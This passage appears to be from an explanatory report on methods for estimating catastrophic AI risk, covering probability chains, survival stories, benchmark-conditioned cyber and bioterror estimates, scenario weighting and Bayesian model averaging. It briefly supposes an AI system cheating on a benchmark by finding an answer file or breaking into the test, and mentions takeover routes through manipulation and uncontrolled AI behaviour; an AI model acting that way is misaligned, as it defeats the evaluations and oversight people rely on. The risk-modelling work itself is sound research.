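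Cappelen and colleagues compare these routes to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention. An accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the probability that the first route fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. If each of the four routes has a 50% chance of failing given the earlier failures, the risk is 6.25%.

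This emphasizes survival but uses the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's argument, multiplying the probabilities of several steps to get the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith had already tried a positive version of his own argument, in which humanity is safe if any one of three premises is false. That version only restated his 5% chance of catastrophe as a 95% chance of safety. Soares objected that it leaves the bias in place, because it still treats one thing going right as enough for survival.

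Soares wanted the chance of survival to be calculated as a product of probabilities. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these were not his own figures. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions, because people might succeed in less than 20 years. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the total would rise from 22.5% to 38%.

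When someone knows very little, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on the model's structure. The figures below come from entering 50% for every probability in the model.

| What the analyst lists | Number of items | Chance of catastrophe with 50% for each |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to catastrophe, all necessary | 6 | 1.6% |
| Steps to catastrophe, all necessary | 3 | 12.5% |
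| Routes to survival, any one sufficient | 4 | 6.25% |
| Conditions for survival, all necessary | 3 | 87.5% |

No row is neutral. If an analyst gets very different answers from two structures, the numbers reflect how the questions are arranged more than any knowledge of AI.

The choice of list also affects which way omissions bias the estimate. In a chain of steps to catastrophe, anything the analyst didn't think of counts as safe, so the result tends to be too low, whereas a list of routes to survival counts anything missing as a catastrophe and tends to give a result that is too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised the second problem as an objection to *AI Survival Stories*. He suggested using its method to set upper bounds and combining it with direct risk models, which supply lower bounds. He also described a missing route, in which safe AI systems hold back dangerous ones. If this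 fifth route had a 50% chance of failure like the others, the estimated risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%.

Responding to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted the extra route and agreed that their method in principle gives an upper bound. They doubted that it overestimates the risk by much, and compared it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. A host who lists illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered nearly all the reasons for staying away, so the unlisted ones hardly matter. But the host has long experience of parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside extremely powerful AI systems, so it is much harder to know whether a list of four or five routes is nearly complete.

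Cappelen and colleagues also think that listing survival stories instead of stories of destruction shifts the burden of proof. Sceptics often dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, but with a list of survival stories they must also explain how humanity would survive and defend that explanation. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the method as assuming that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out, whereas most of the debate starts from survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related worry about Carlsmith's report, arguing that asking how to avoid a catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, may bias estimates downwards.

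Changing the starting point of an estimate can reveal neglected assumptions, but it adds no evidence about AI. Suppose an analyst can defend a 5% chance of catastrophe through listed steps and an 80% chance of survival through listed routes. Neither list covers the remaining 15%, so the risk is 5% if survival is the default and 20% if destruction is. Reporting both figures is more informative than choosing one, as long as both lists cover the same harm and period. Carlsmith's report and *AI Survival Stories* don't meet this condition, because Carlsmith's report stops at 2070 while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years.

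In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of *AI Survival Stories*, Grossi (2025) criticises "linear" risk models of this kind. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour any possibility over another, the probability of catastrophe is higher than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another. When probabilities are split equally, the estimate depends heavily on how the possibilities are described. Giving each of the four layers a 50% chance of failure makes the risk 6.25%. Treating the four survival stories and the catastrophe as five equally likely outcomes makes it 20%. The underlying argument in *AI Survival Stories* has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will destroy humanity if they do. Giving each premise a 50% probability makes the risk 25%.

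Grossi also argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate. Option uncertainty usually means doubt about the consequences of a choice, such as whether a research ban would stop secret projects. State-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of possibilities is complete. Better numbers for the four layers would not remove either kind.

### A fuller network

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project tried to place Carlsmith's chain in a larger structure. Its researchers rebuilt his argument as an interactive diagram in which users can enter their own probabilities and see how the result changes. They also added general reasons to doubt long-range predictions, such as the poor record of similar forecasts. Their wider aim was to compare several conflicting risk models, treating them like competing experts, instead of relying on a single chain.

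Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model found problems with the steps. They thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural stage in some takeovers, such as a quiet one that relies on manipulation and economic pressure. They also found that Carlsmith's third premise covers several different worlds. Even if safe AI systems are much harder to build, careful developers may have some and use them for defence while reckless competitors deploy dangerous ones. Anyone estimating the probability of the fourth premise therefore has to average over worlds with such defenders, worlds with early warnings and worlds where a takeover happens too fast for any response. Several participants suggested splitting the third premise to ask separately whether anyone builds dangerous AI systems and how hard it is to build safe ones.

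On the dispute between Soares and Carlsmith, participants agreed that Carlsmith's chain leans towards optimism, but thought a chain of conditions for survival would be too pessimistic. They recommended giving general doubts about prediction as much weight as the model's own estimate. That weight is a judgement, and so are the probabilities inside the network. One expert may answer 15% and another 80% to the same question.

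## Conditioning on what an AI system can do

Experts who give widely different estimates of AI risk may have different AI systems in mind. One may picture a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests, and another a far more capable system that anyone can download and alter. An analyst can remove this source of disagreement by describing a class of AI systems and asking what the risk would be if they were in use.

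### Capability, access and safeguards

The description has to cover what the systems can do, who can use them, and what stops people from using them for harm. If a developer publishes a system's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone with suitable computers can run the system and train it to stop refusing requests. A developer that keeps the weights private can instead offer a service that refuses some requests, and can monitor it for misuse.

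In the invented example, misuse had a 6% chance of causing the catastrophe under fast progress and weak safeguards. That scenario requires only that some country lets companies release advanced systems without an outside test, so companies could still either release open weights or offer guarded services. Suppose the analyst thinks the risk from misuse is 10% with open weights and 2% with guarded services, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 6%, but once the analyst knows which form of access companies have chosen, the estimate should be 10% or 2%.

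Capability is harder to describe, because nobody can directly measure how much an AI system would help a criminal. Analysts therefore condition the inputs of a risk model on a key risk indicator, which is a measurable property of the AI system. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues list four possible sources for this indicator: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score; red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system; uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI; and incident reports, which describe harm that has already happened. They considered red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive, but chose benchmarks because they are cheap and work on every new system, whereas an uplift study covers one system and soon goes out of date.

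### Nine cyberattack scenarios

For each of SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios, Murray and colleagues calculated

expected yearly damage = attackers × yearly attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the annual damage would more than double, to $20.7 million.

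To make these factors depend on capability, the team used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty, chose five from each, and linked every factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant. For each of the five tasks, experts estimated the factor's value assuming that task was the hardest an AI system could do. A task counted as the hardest if the system solved it and all easier ones more than nine times in ten but mostly failed at anything harder. The experts also had to infer what else such a system could do. One scenario had ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates.

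The probability of success depends on a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before. Conditioning every step on a benchmark result also accounts for some of the dependence between steps, since an AI system that helps with one can often help with the next. The risk model omits other links. If an attack became more profitable, more criminals would probably attempt it and victims would probably spend more on defence, but the model holds defences constant.

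Murray and colleagues compared a baseline, in which attackers get no meaningful help from AI, with two other settings. The first represents the best AI systems of late 2025 and combines the results of two systems, one that solved 55% of Cybench and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second represents hypothetical systems that reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven scenarios, with the largest relative increase in phishing by hobbyists. Assuming fully solved benchmarks raised the estimates significantly further and generally increased their uncertainty. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. Neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

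The paired scenarios did not clearly show whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. For ransom attacks, the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. For sabotage, AI drew relatively more attackers to large facilities, but successful attacks increased less at large facilities than at small ones.

### How much the cyber results can support

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, a ransom attack on small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransom scenario, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. As a result, the human experts'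 estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The eight simulated scenarios may therefore understate the risk.

Risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransom attacks on large companies, but these results are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the average. Suppose an attack normally costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI doubles the normal cost but leaves out the rare disaster gives an average of $2 million. AI then appears to cut the average damage by two-thirds, even though the estimator thinks it makes a typical attack worse.

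The indicator is weakest for phishing, the scenario with the largest increase. Phishing depends on deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests that. The simulated experts justified their estimates by citing AI systems' existing ability to write personalised emails and research targets. Those reasons may be sound, but the benchmark scores provided little evidence for them.

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for setting priorities and judging the direction of change. This is reasonable when the scenarios differ greatly, but the forgotten-disaster problem can reverse even the direction of a small change.

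The estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because people could still get around the protections on even the most advanced systems. They suggest adding a factor later for the probability that an attacker obtains the dangerous capability. This factor should apply only to the increase due to AI, because attackers without access can still work as they did before. In the invented calculation, AI raised the damage from $10 million to $20.7 million. If attackers had a 60% chance of getting access, the expected damage would be $10 million + 0.6 × $10.7 million, or $16.4 million. Multiplying the whole $20.7 million by 0.6 would give $12.4 million, which is too low because safeguards on the AI system don't prevent attacks that need no AI.

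### Conditions based on what people can do

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has based conditional risk estimates on the results of hypothetical uplift studies instead of benchmark scores. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. It also supposes significant results in a study of operational risk. Under these conditions, the yearly probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

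GovAI equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Dividing the deaths by the probability gives the implied average death toll per epidemic, which is about 1.7 million if the 10,000 deaths refer to the full 0.6% and 2 million if they refer only to the increase of 0.5 percentage points. Someone who expects most such epidemics to be much smaller could accept the 0.6% and still reject the estimate of expected deaths.

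The condition is closer to the harm than a Cybench score, since it describes what people with little experience could do with AI. Estimating the remaining steps still requires judgement, including about whether anyone who could make the virus would want to release it. Reviewers with relevant expertise and forecasters arrived at similar median ranges, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) specifies the whole class of AI systems. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti consider worms that destroy or lock data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. The main obstacle to building one is obtaining an "elite exploit", code that can take control of more than ten million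 computers remotely without any action by their users.

The condition is that a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI systems let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, the systems have open weights and no safeguards. In the baseline, AI does not improve further.

Their risk model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the probability that it could launch such a worm by the probability that at least one of its members would be willing to. They then calculate the chance that at least one class attacks, assuming independence, and multiply it by the damage. They count only the first major attack, because it might inspire imitators or lead victims to improve their defences. In this model, the new capability would raise expected damage by roughly $1–10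 billion a year.

### A second estimate without the risk model

Halstead and Righetti also asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the overall risk directly, to account for model uncertainty. Someone who thinks the risk model omits an important cause can include it in a direct answer. The table shows the median answers for 2026. The baseline probabilities come from dividing the conditional probabilities by the increases that Halstead and Righetti report, so they are approximate.

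| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, given the capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, given the capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The experts and superforecasters disagree much more about the level of risk than about how much the capability would multiply it. Conditioning on the capability raises the probability of a $10 billion worm 3.5-fold for the experts and threefold for the superforecasters, but the experts' conditional probability is nearly three times the superforecasters'.

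The direct answers also conflict. Halstead and Righetti used the experts' baseline probability of a $10 billion worm to calculate an expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from the first major attack. The same experts gave $15 billion when asked about all such worms. Smaller worms are unlikely to explain the gap, because a few very large attacks should account for most of the damage. Rare extremes explain part of it, since the median expert gave a baseline probability of 0.095% to total damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds about $1 billion to $9.5 billion to the expected damage. Halstead and Righetti found the baseline estimates for total damage implausible, because history suggests about $1 billion a year, and gave more weight to their other methods.

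The top of each 90% interval in their risk model is roughly ten to a hundred times the bottom. They describe the figures as order-of-magnitude guides and explain why the survey is fragile. The first wave had 21 respondents, including eight experts, and only four experts answered the second. The experts were people the organisers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Before answering, the respondents had read a 16-page version of the report without its probability estimates. Agreement between the risk model and the direct estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the respondents had formed their views independently of the report.

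Respondents also compared open weights with two other release policies. Under one, companies offer only a guarded service. Under the other, selected defenders get unrestricted access four months before the weights become public. The median respondent thought each policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected a guarded service to stop mainly less skilled attackers, since more capable ones could get past the protections. A single access factor for all attackers, like the 60% in the invented calculation, would therefore be too high for hobbyists, who might have a 20% chance of obtaining the capability, and too low for state hackers, who might have a 90% chance.

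### When the condition arrives early

According to the report's summary, the median expert in the survey's first wave expected AI to reach the elite-exploit condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. A later section of the report gives 2032 and 2030. Soon after the survey ended, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two from the same set in several hundred attempts.

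When they wrote, Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had met their condition, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight version without those safeguards would meet it.

As in the invented example, news about which condition holds changes the overall risk but not the conditional estimates. The experts' probabilities were 12% in the baseline and 41% given the capability, so someone who raised the chance that the condition holds from 5% to 60% would raise their total from about 13% to about 29%. This calculation is rough because it treats every world where the condition isn't met as one where AI has stopped improving. A world where a tenth of moderately skilled hackers could write elite exploits, for example, fits neither description.

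An early arrival can also change the conditional risk, since people may have had less time to prepare. In the worm survey, the condition referred to a study at the end of 2025, and the damage was to occur in 2026. If the capability arrives in another year, the analyst has to check whether computers are as vulnerable then as the respondents assumed.

### When the benchmark stops separating systems

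A benchmark saturates when the best systems solve nearly all its tasks. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in the version of the results they used for late 2025. They chose benchmarks that were not yet saturated, but at this pace such benchmarks can saturate within a year or two.

SaferAI's risk model would give the same estimate for any two systems that solve every task in its two benchmarks, even if they differed as much as Mythos and Opus 4.6 did on the Firefox flaws. The setting with fully solved benchmarks therefore represents the highest capability the benchmarks can measure, and a more capable system could still pose more risk.

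A system can also get a high score because its developer trained it on the benchmark's tasks, in which case the score exaggerates what it could do in a real attack. Adding harder tasks would help with saturation, but the experts' estimates refer to particular tasks, so the experts would have to make new estimates for the added tasks.

### When the measurement is ambiguous

Even an unsaturated benchmark can place the same system at different levels, depending on how success is defined. Under SaferAI's methodology, experts imagine a system that solves a task more than nine times in ten, but its cyber study defines a system's level by the hardest task it completes in a single attempt. A system that solves a task half the time could pass on that attempt and receive a risk estimate meant for a much more reliable system.

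AI systems also don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty. A system might fail the twentieth task but solve the thirtieth. The team then has to choose a level that only approximately describes the system, and different reasonable choices can lead to different risk estimates.

Cheating creates a similar problem. Suppose a system solves 20 of 40 tasks properly, gets eight more by finding a file with the answers, and fails the other 12. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the tester removes those eight tasks. Finding an answer file may not be evidence that the system could attack a real company, but breaking into a protected part of the test to reach the file could require the same skill. An analyst who can't tell which happened should calculate the risk for each score and report the range.

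Results also depend on who operates the system. Halstead and Righetti caution that Anthropic's expert teams produced the published Mythos results, with very large computing budgets and no independent check. Their condition is about moderately skilled hackers, who might get much less from the same system.

### Using an estimate for a different class

New AI systems arrive faster than experts can finish a long set of estimates, so analysts often want to reuse old ones. With SaferAI's approach, they can do this when the hardest task a new system solves falls in difficulty between two tasks the experts considered. The system's risk should then lie between the two estimates, if access, safeguards and defences are unchanged and the benchmark is still a good guide to the relevant skills. If the system solves a task harder than any the experts considered, their answers are only a starting point for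 a new judgement.

An estimate with a single threshold is less flexible. GovAI puts the risk at 0.6% if the share of undergraduates who can make a complex virus rises by ten percentage points. Other things being equal, the risk should be at least 0.6% for a rise of 30 points and at most 0.6% for a rise of five, but the estimate doesn't give a more exact figure for either.

When the baseline has changed, it may be safer to carry over the relative increase than the level of risk. If better security had halved the baseline chance of a $10 billion worm from 12% to 6%, applying the experts' 3.5-fold increase would give 21% instead of 41%. This assumes that the new security doesn't also block the AI-assisted attacks. The method also fails for attacks that nobody attempts today, because the baseline is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers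 attacking the control systems of a uranium plant.

Estimates also go out of date because defenders use AI. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI tools for finding and exploiting flaws to raise the risk in the first weeks or months, because users take time to install patches. The longer-term effect is less clear, since companies can use the same tools to remove flaws before they release new software. GovAI's estimate of 0.6% a year would amount to 5.8% over ten years only if neither AI systems nor defences changed.

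The analyst in the invented example has a similar problem, because a system that can do a month of a software engineer's work meets the condition for fast progress whether it appears at the end of 2027 or the end of 2030. The earlier date leaves three more years for a catastrophe before the end of 2035. If the analyst had assumed a date close to 2030, an arrival in 2027 would be a reason to raise both the weight on the fast-progress scenarios and the conditional risks under them.

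## Weighting scenarios and risk models when it is unclear which applies

The analyst in the invented example doesn't know which background scenario will come true, or whether the risk models used to estimate the conditional risks are any good. A weighted average can account for both uncertainties, but weights on scenarios mean something different from weights on risk models, because exactly one background scenario will come true, while all the risk models may be wrong.

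### Averaging over background scenarios

For background scenarios, the law of total probability requires the weighted average that gave the 2.35%, and other averages give wrong answers. The weighted geometric mean, which is one way to combine different people's estimates, would make the total in the invented example

0.001^0.5 × 0.01^0.3 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.5%

instead of 2.35%. This can't be right, because the analyst gives a fifth of the weight to fast progress with weak safeguards and expects a tenth of those worlds to end in catastrophe. That alone comes to 2%.

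The overall risk also has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional risks. An analyst who gives conditional risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10% but an overall risk of 12% has made a mistake.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for scenario weights, conditional forecasts and unconditional forecasts in one survey, so readers can check them against one another. The survey concerned the US economy, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasts of catastrophes. Its respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters. They considered three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. Under slow progress, AI systems can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, they can do almost all such jobs that take five days. Under rapid progress, they surpass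 people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match for the world in 2030. Some scenario will always be the best match, so no residual scenario is necessary. But a world in which AI systems do brilliant research and robots still can't load a dishwasher would be assigned to a scenario that describes it badly.

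The exact wording of the question also matters. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of a panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30% if asked what share will choose it, but 0% if asked how likely a majority is to choose it.

The table combines the economists' average weights with their median 2050 forecasts of labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reproduces these forecasts from the study.

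| AI progress by 2030 | Average weight | Participation in 2050 | Weight × participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 59.2% | 22.9% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 57.0% | 27.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 55.0% | 7.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 57.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, gives the economists' unconditional forecast as 58%. An exact match would be a coincidence, since the weights are means and the forecasts are medians. The survey team also encouraged consistency by contacting respondents whose weights didn't add up to 100% or whose conditional forecasts contradicted their unconditional ones. These corrections probably don't explain most of the agreement, because the group forecasts were similar before and after them.

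The weights have little effect on this result. Superforecasters gave 45% to slow progress and 12.6% to rapid progress, but combining their weights with the economists' participation forecasts still gives 57.7%. The three medians span only 4.2 percentage points, whereas the economists' 80% range within the rapid scenario alone is 45.5% to 61%. This fits another of Karger and colleagues' findings, that experts disagree about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI systems would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

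In the invented example, the weights matter much more, because the highest conditional risk is a hundred times the lowest. If the analyst doubles the weight on fast progress with weak safeguards from 0.2 to 0.4 and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the total rises from 2.35% to 4.26%, almost as much as it would if the conditional risk in that scenario doubled.

### When the risk model may be unsound

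A risk model's result also depends on a condition that analysts rarely state. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability of catastrophe is really the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Since A is either true or false, the law of total probability gives

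P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a risk model gives a probability of 0.01%. The analyst thinks that the risk model has a 95% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 2% if it isn't. The total is

0.01% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.05 = 0.0095% + 0.1% = 0.11%,

which is eleven times the risk model's figure. More than nine-tenths of the total comes from the 5% chance that the risk model is unsound. Better data for the risk model's inputs would therefore achieve very little. Even if such data halved the 0.01%, the total would only fall from about 0.110% to 0.105%.

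Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had published no probability for this, but one of them, Mangano, spoke of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument for that figure had a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the total would be about 10⁻¹⁸. This is still negligible, but it is 10²² times higher than Mangano's figure.

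Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument makes the risk more uncertain without making it higher, since the error could go either way. But when the calculated probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so correcting for this doubt nearly always raises the estimate. For the same reason, it lowers estimates close to 100%.

The correction is small in the middle of the scale if the argument is reliable. Applying the 95% and 2% from above to each scenario in the invented example nearly doubles the risk under slow progress, from 0.1% to 0.195%. But the risk under weak safeguards falls only from 10% to 9.6%, and the total hardly changes, from 2.35% to 2.33%. The correction matters more for a company that claims its AI system is almost harmless than for an analyst who thinks the risk is substantial. Less reliable risk models need a larger correction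 at any level of risk. If the analyst thought the risk model for weak safeguards had only a 60% chance of being sound, the 10% would fall to 6.8%.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues separate three ways for an argument to fail. The background theory can be inadequate, the model built from it can leave out something important, or somebody can make a mistake in the calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity and builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved. The model may still be wrong if the astronomer ignores another planet whose gravity affects the asteroid's path. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are good enough, and if calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

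P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Multiplying probabilities of 98%, 98% and 99% gives the 95% in the example above. "Good enough" means accurate enough for the question, because no risk model would be sound if it had to be literally true.

Retraction rates give a lower bound on how many scientific papers are seriously flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted. According to a study that Ord and colleagues cite, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. Most such errors would not turn a safe conclusion into a dangerous one, so 11% is too high an estimate of the share of arguments that are unsound.

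These figures come from established sciences, and risk models of advanced AI are not based on any theory as well tested as gravity. It would be hard to defend a 98% chance of being adequate for a model of how criminals, companies and AI systems will behave in 2035.

The risk if the argument is unsound, P(X | not A), is even harder to estimate, because the analyst has to judge it without the risk model's help. If the analyst puts the chance of a flaw between 1% and 20%, and the risk given a flaw between 0.5% and 5%, the total risk ranges from 0.015% to 1%, even though the risk model's estimate stays at 0.01%. Direct estimates from people who know the risk model's weaknesses can provide evidence. Halstead and Righetti collected such estimates for computer worms.

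A second risk model can reduce the problem if it doesn't depend on the first. If two risk models both give 0.01% and each has an independent 5% chance of being unsound, both are unsound only 0.25% of the time. Assuming one sound model is enough, the total risk estimate falls from 0.11% to 0.015%. But two risk models of AI misuse may rely on the same benchmark or the same experts. A 3% chance of a shared flaw would alone contribute 0.06%, four times the total for independent models.

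### Bayesian model averaging

An analyst with several rival risk models can give each of them a weight and update the weights as evidence comes in. This method is called Bayesian model averaging. For risk models M₁, …, Mₙ and data D, the probability of a harm H is

P(H | D) = P(H | M₁, D) × P(M₁ | D) + … + P(H | Mₙ, D) × P(Mₙ | D),

and Bayes' theorem gives the weight of each risk model:

P(Mₖ | D) = P(D | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) / [P(D | M₁) × P(M₁) + … + P(D | Mₙ) × P(Mₙ)].

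A risk model gains weight when the data were more probable under it than under its rivals.

Suppose one risk model gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% a year and another gives it 2%, and the analyst starts with equal weights. Three years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of this was 0.999³, or 99.7%, under the low-risk model and 0.98³, or 94.1%, under the high-risk one. The weights become

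99.7 / (99.7 + 94.1) = 51.4% and 94.1 / (99.7 + 94.1) = 48.6%.

The average yearly risk falls only from 1.05% to 1.02%. It would take about 114 years without a catastrophe to lower the high-risk model's weight to 10%, whereas a single catastrophe would raise it from 50% to about 95%.

The analyst can learn faster from smaller events if the risk models also give probabilities for those. Suppose incidents occur independently, and the low-risk model implies an average of two serious incidents a year and the high-risk model six. If five occur in one year, the weight of the high-risk model rises from 50% to about 82%. The new weights are only as good as each risk model's link between incidents and catastrophes, because a risk model could be right about common incidents and badly wrong about the rare event that kills a million people.

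When the data provide so little evidence about which model applies, the starting weights largely determine the answer, and it is easy to choose them carelessly. If one research team publishes three versions of the low-risk model and another publishes one high-risk model, giving all four equal weight reduces the average yearly risk from 1.05% to 0.58% only because the first team published more versions. The analyst should divide the weight between the two approaches first, and then among the versions of each.

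### When no candidate is right

Bayesian model averaging treats the weights as probabilities that each candidate is correct. If all the candidates are wrong, more data can make the result worse. Suppose two risk models put the yearly chance of a ransom attack on a hospital at 0.1% and 2%, while the true figure is 1%. Records covering 10,000 hospitals for a year show 100 attacks. The expected number is about 10 at 0.1% and about 200 at 2%. A count of 100 is far less improbable at 2%, so almost all the weight goes to that figure, which is twice the true risk.

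Stacking avoids this by looking for the combination that predicts best, without assuming that any one candidate is true. The analyst chooses weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and all adding up to one, that make the following sum as large as possible:

log[w₁p₁(y₁) + … + wₙpₙ(y₁)] + log[w₁p₁(y₂) + … + wₙpₙ(y₂)] + …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the observations, and pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that candidate k gives to observation i when the analyst fits it without that observation. In the hospital example, stacking gives about 53% of the weight to the low figure and 47% to the high one, because that combination produces the observed rate of 1%.

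For catastrophes, stacking is worse than Bayesian averaging. After a single year without a catastrophe, the combination of models with the best score is the one with the lowest risk, so stacking puts all the weight on the model that puts the risk at 0.1%. Stacking needs many observations, including both years with a catastrophe and years without one, and its risk estimate would be too low after a short period of good luck.

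Neither method can produce a result outside the range of its candidates. If the true yearly risk is 5%, no average of 0.1% and 2% will reach it. The analyst can add a third possibility, that neither candidate is right, as with a residual scenario. If this possibility has a weight of 10% and a yearly risk of 5%, and the two candidates have weights of 45% each, the average rises from 1.05% to 1.4%. The 10% and the 5% are judgements, much like those in Ord and colleagues' correction.

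### Same inputs, different structure

Two risk models can give different answers from the same inputs because an analyst has to decide how the inputs fit together, including how to treat timing. In the invented table, uncontrolled behaviour has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe under fast progress and weak safeguards. Suppose the analyst reached this figure with a chain of steps without dates, and left out the possibility that researchers find a reliable way to control AI systems first. This seemed reasonable because the analyst's median date was 2033 for the catastrophe, if it happens, and 2036 for the discovery.

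Comparing only the median dates leaves out the cases in which the order is reversed. Suppose a catastrophe would come in 2031, 2033 or 2035, and the discovery in 2032, 2036 or 2040, with each date in a set equally likely and the two dates independent. The discovery comes first in two of the nine combinations and prevents the catastrophe in those cases, which lowers the risk from 5% to 3.9%.

Independence is also an assumption about structure. If faster research brings both dates forward together, a catastrophe in 2031 is paired with a discovery in 2032, 2033 with 2036, and 2035 with 2040. The discovery never comes first, and the risk is 5% again. If caution delays dangerous AI systems and also speeds up safety research, the latest catastrophe is paired with the earliest discovery, and the risk is 3.3%. All three versions give each date the same probability, so an analyst who improved the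 estimates of those dates would still not know which of the three answers to use.

A more detailed risk model is not always better. Jackson and colleagues criticise most current risk models for representing a single moment, with one likely attack and fixed defences, when attackers and defenders respond to each other. Analysts could add time steps or feedback between the two sides, but each addition needs more inputs. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most analysts assume no correlations. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

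### Comparing several risk models

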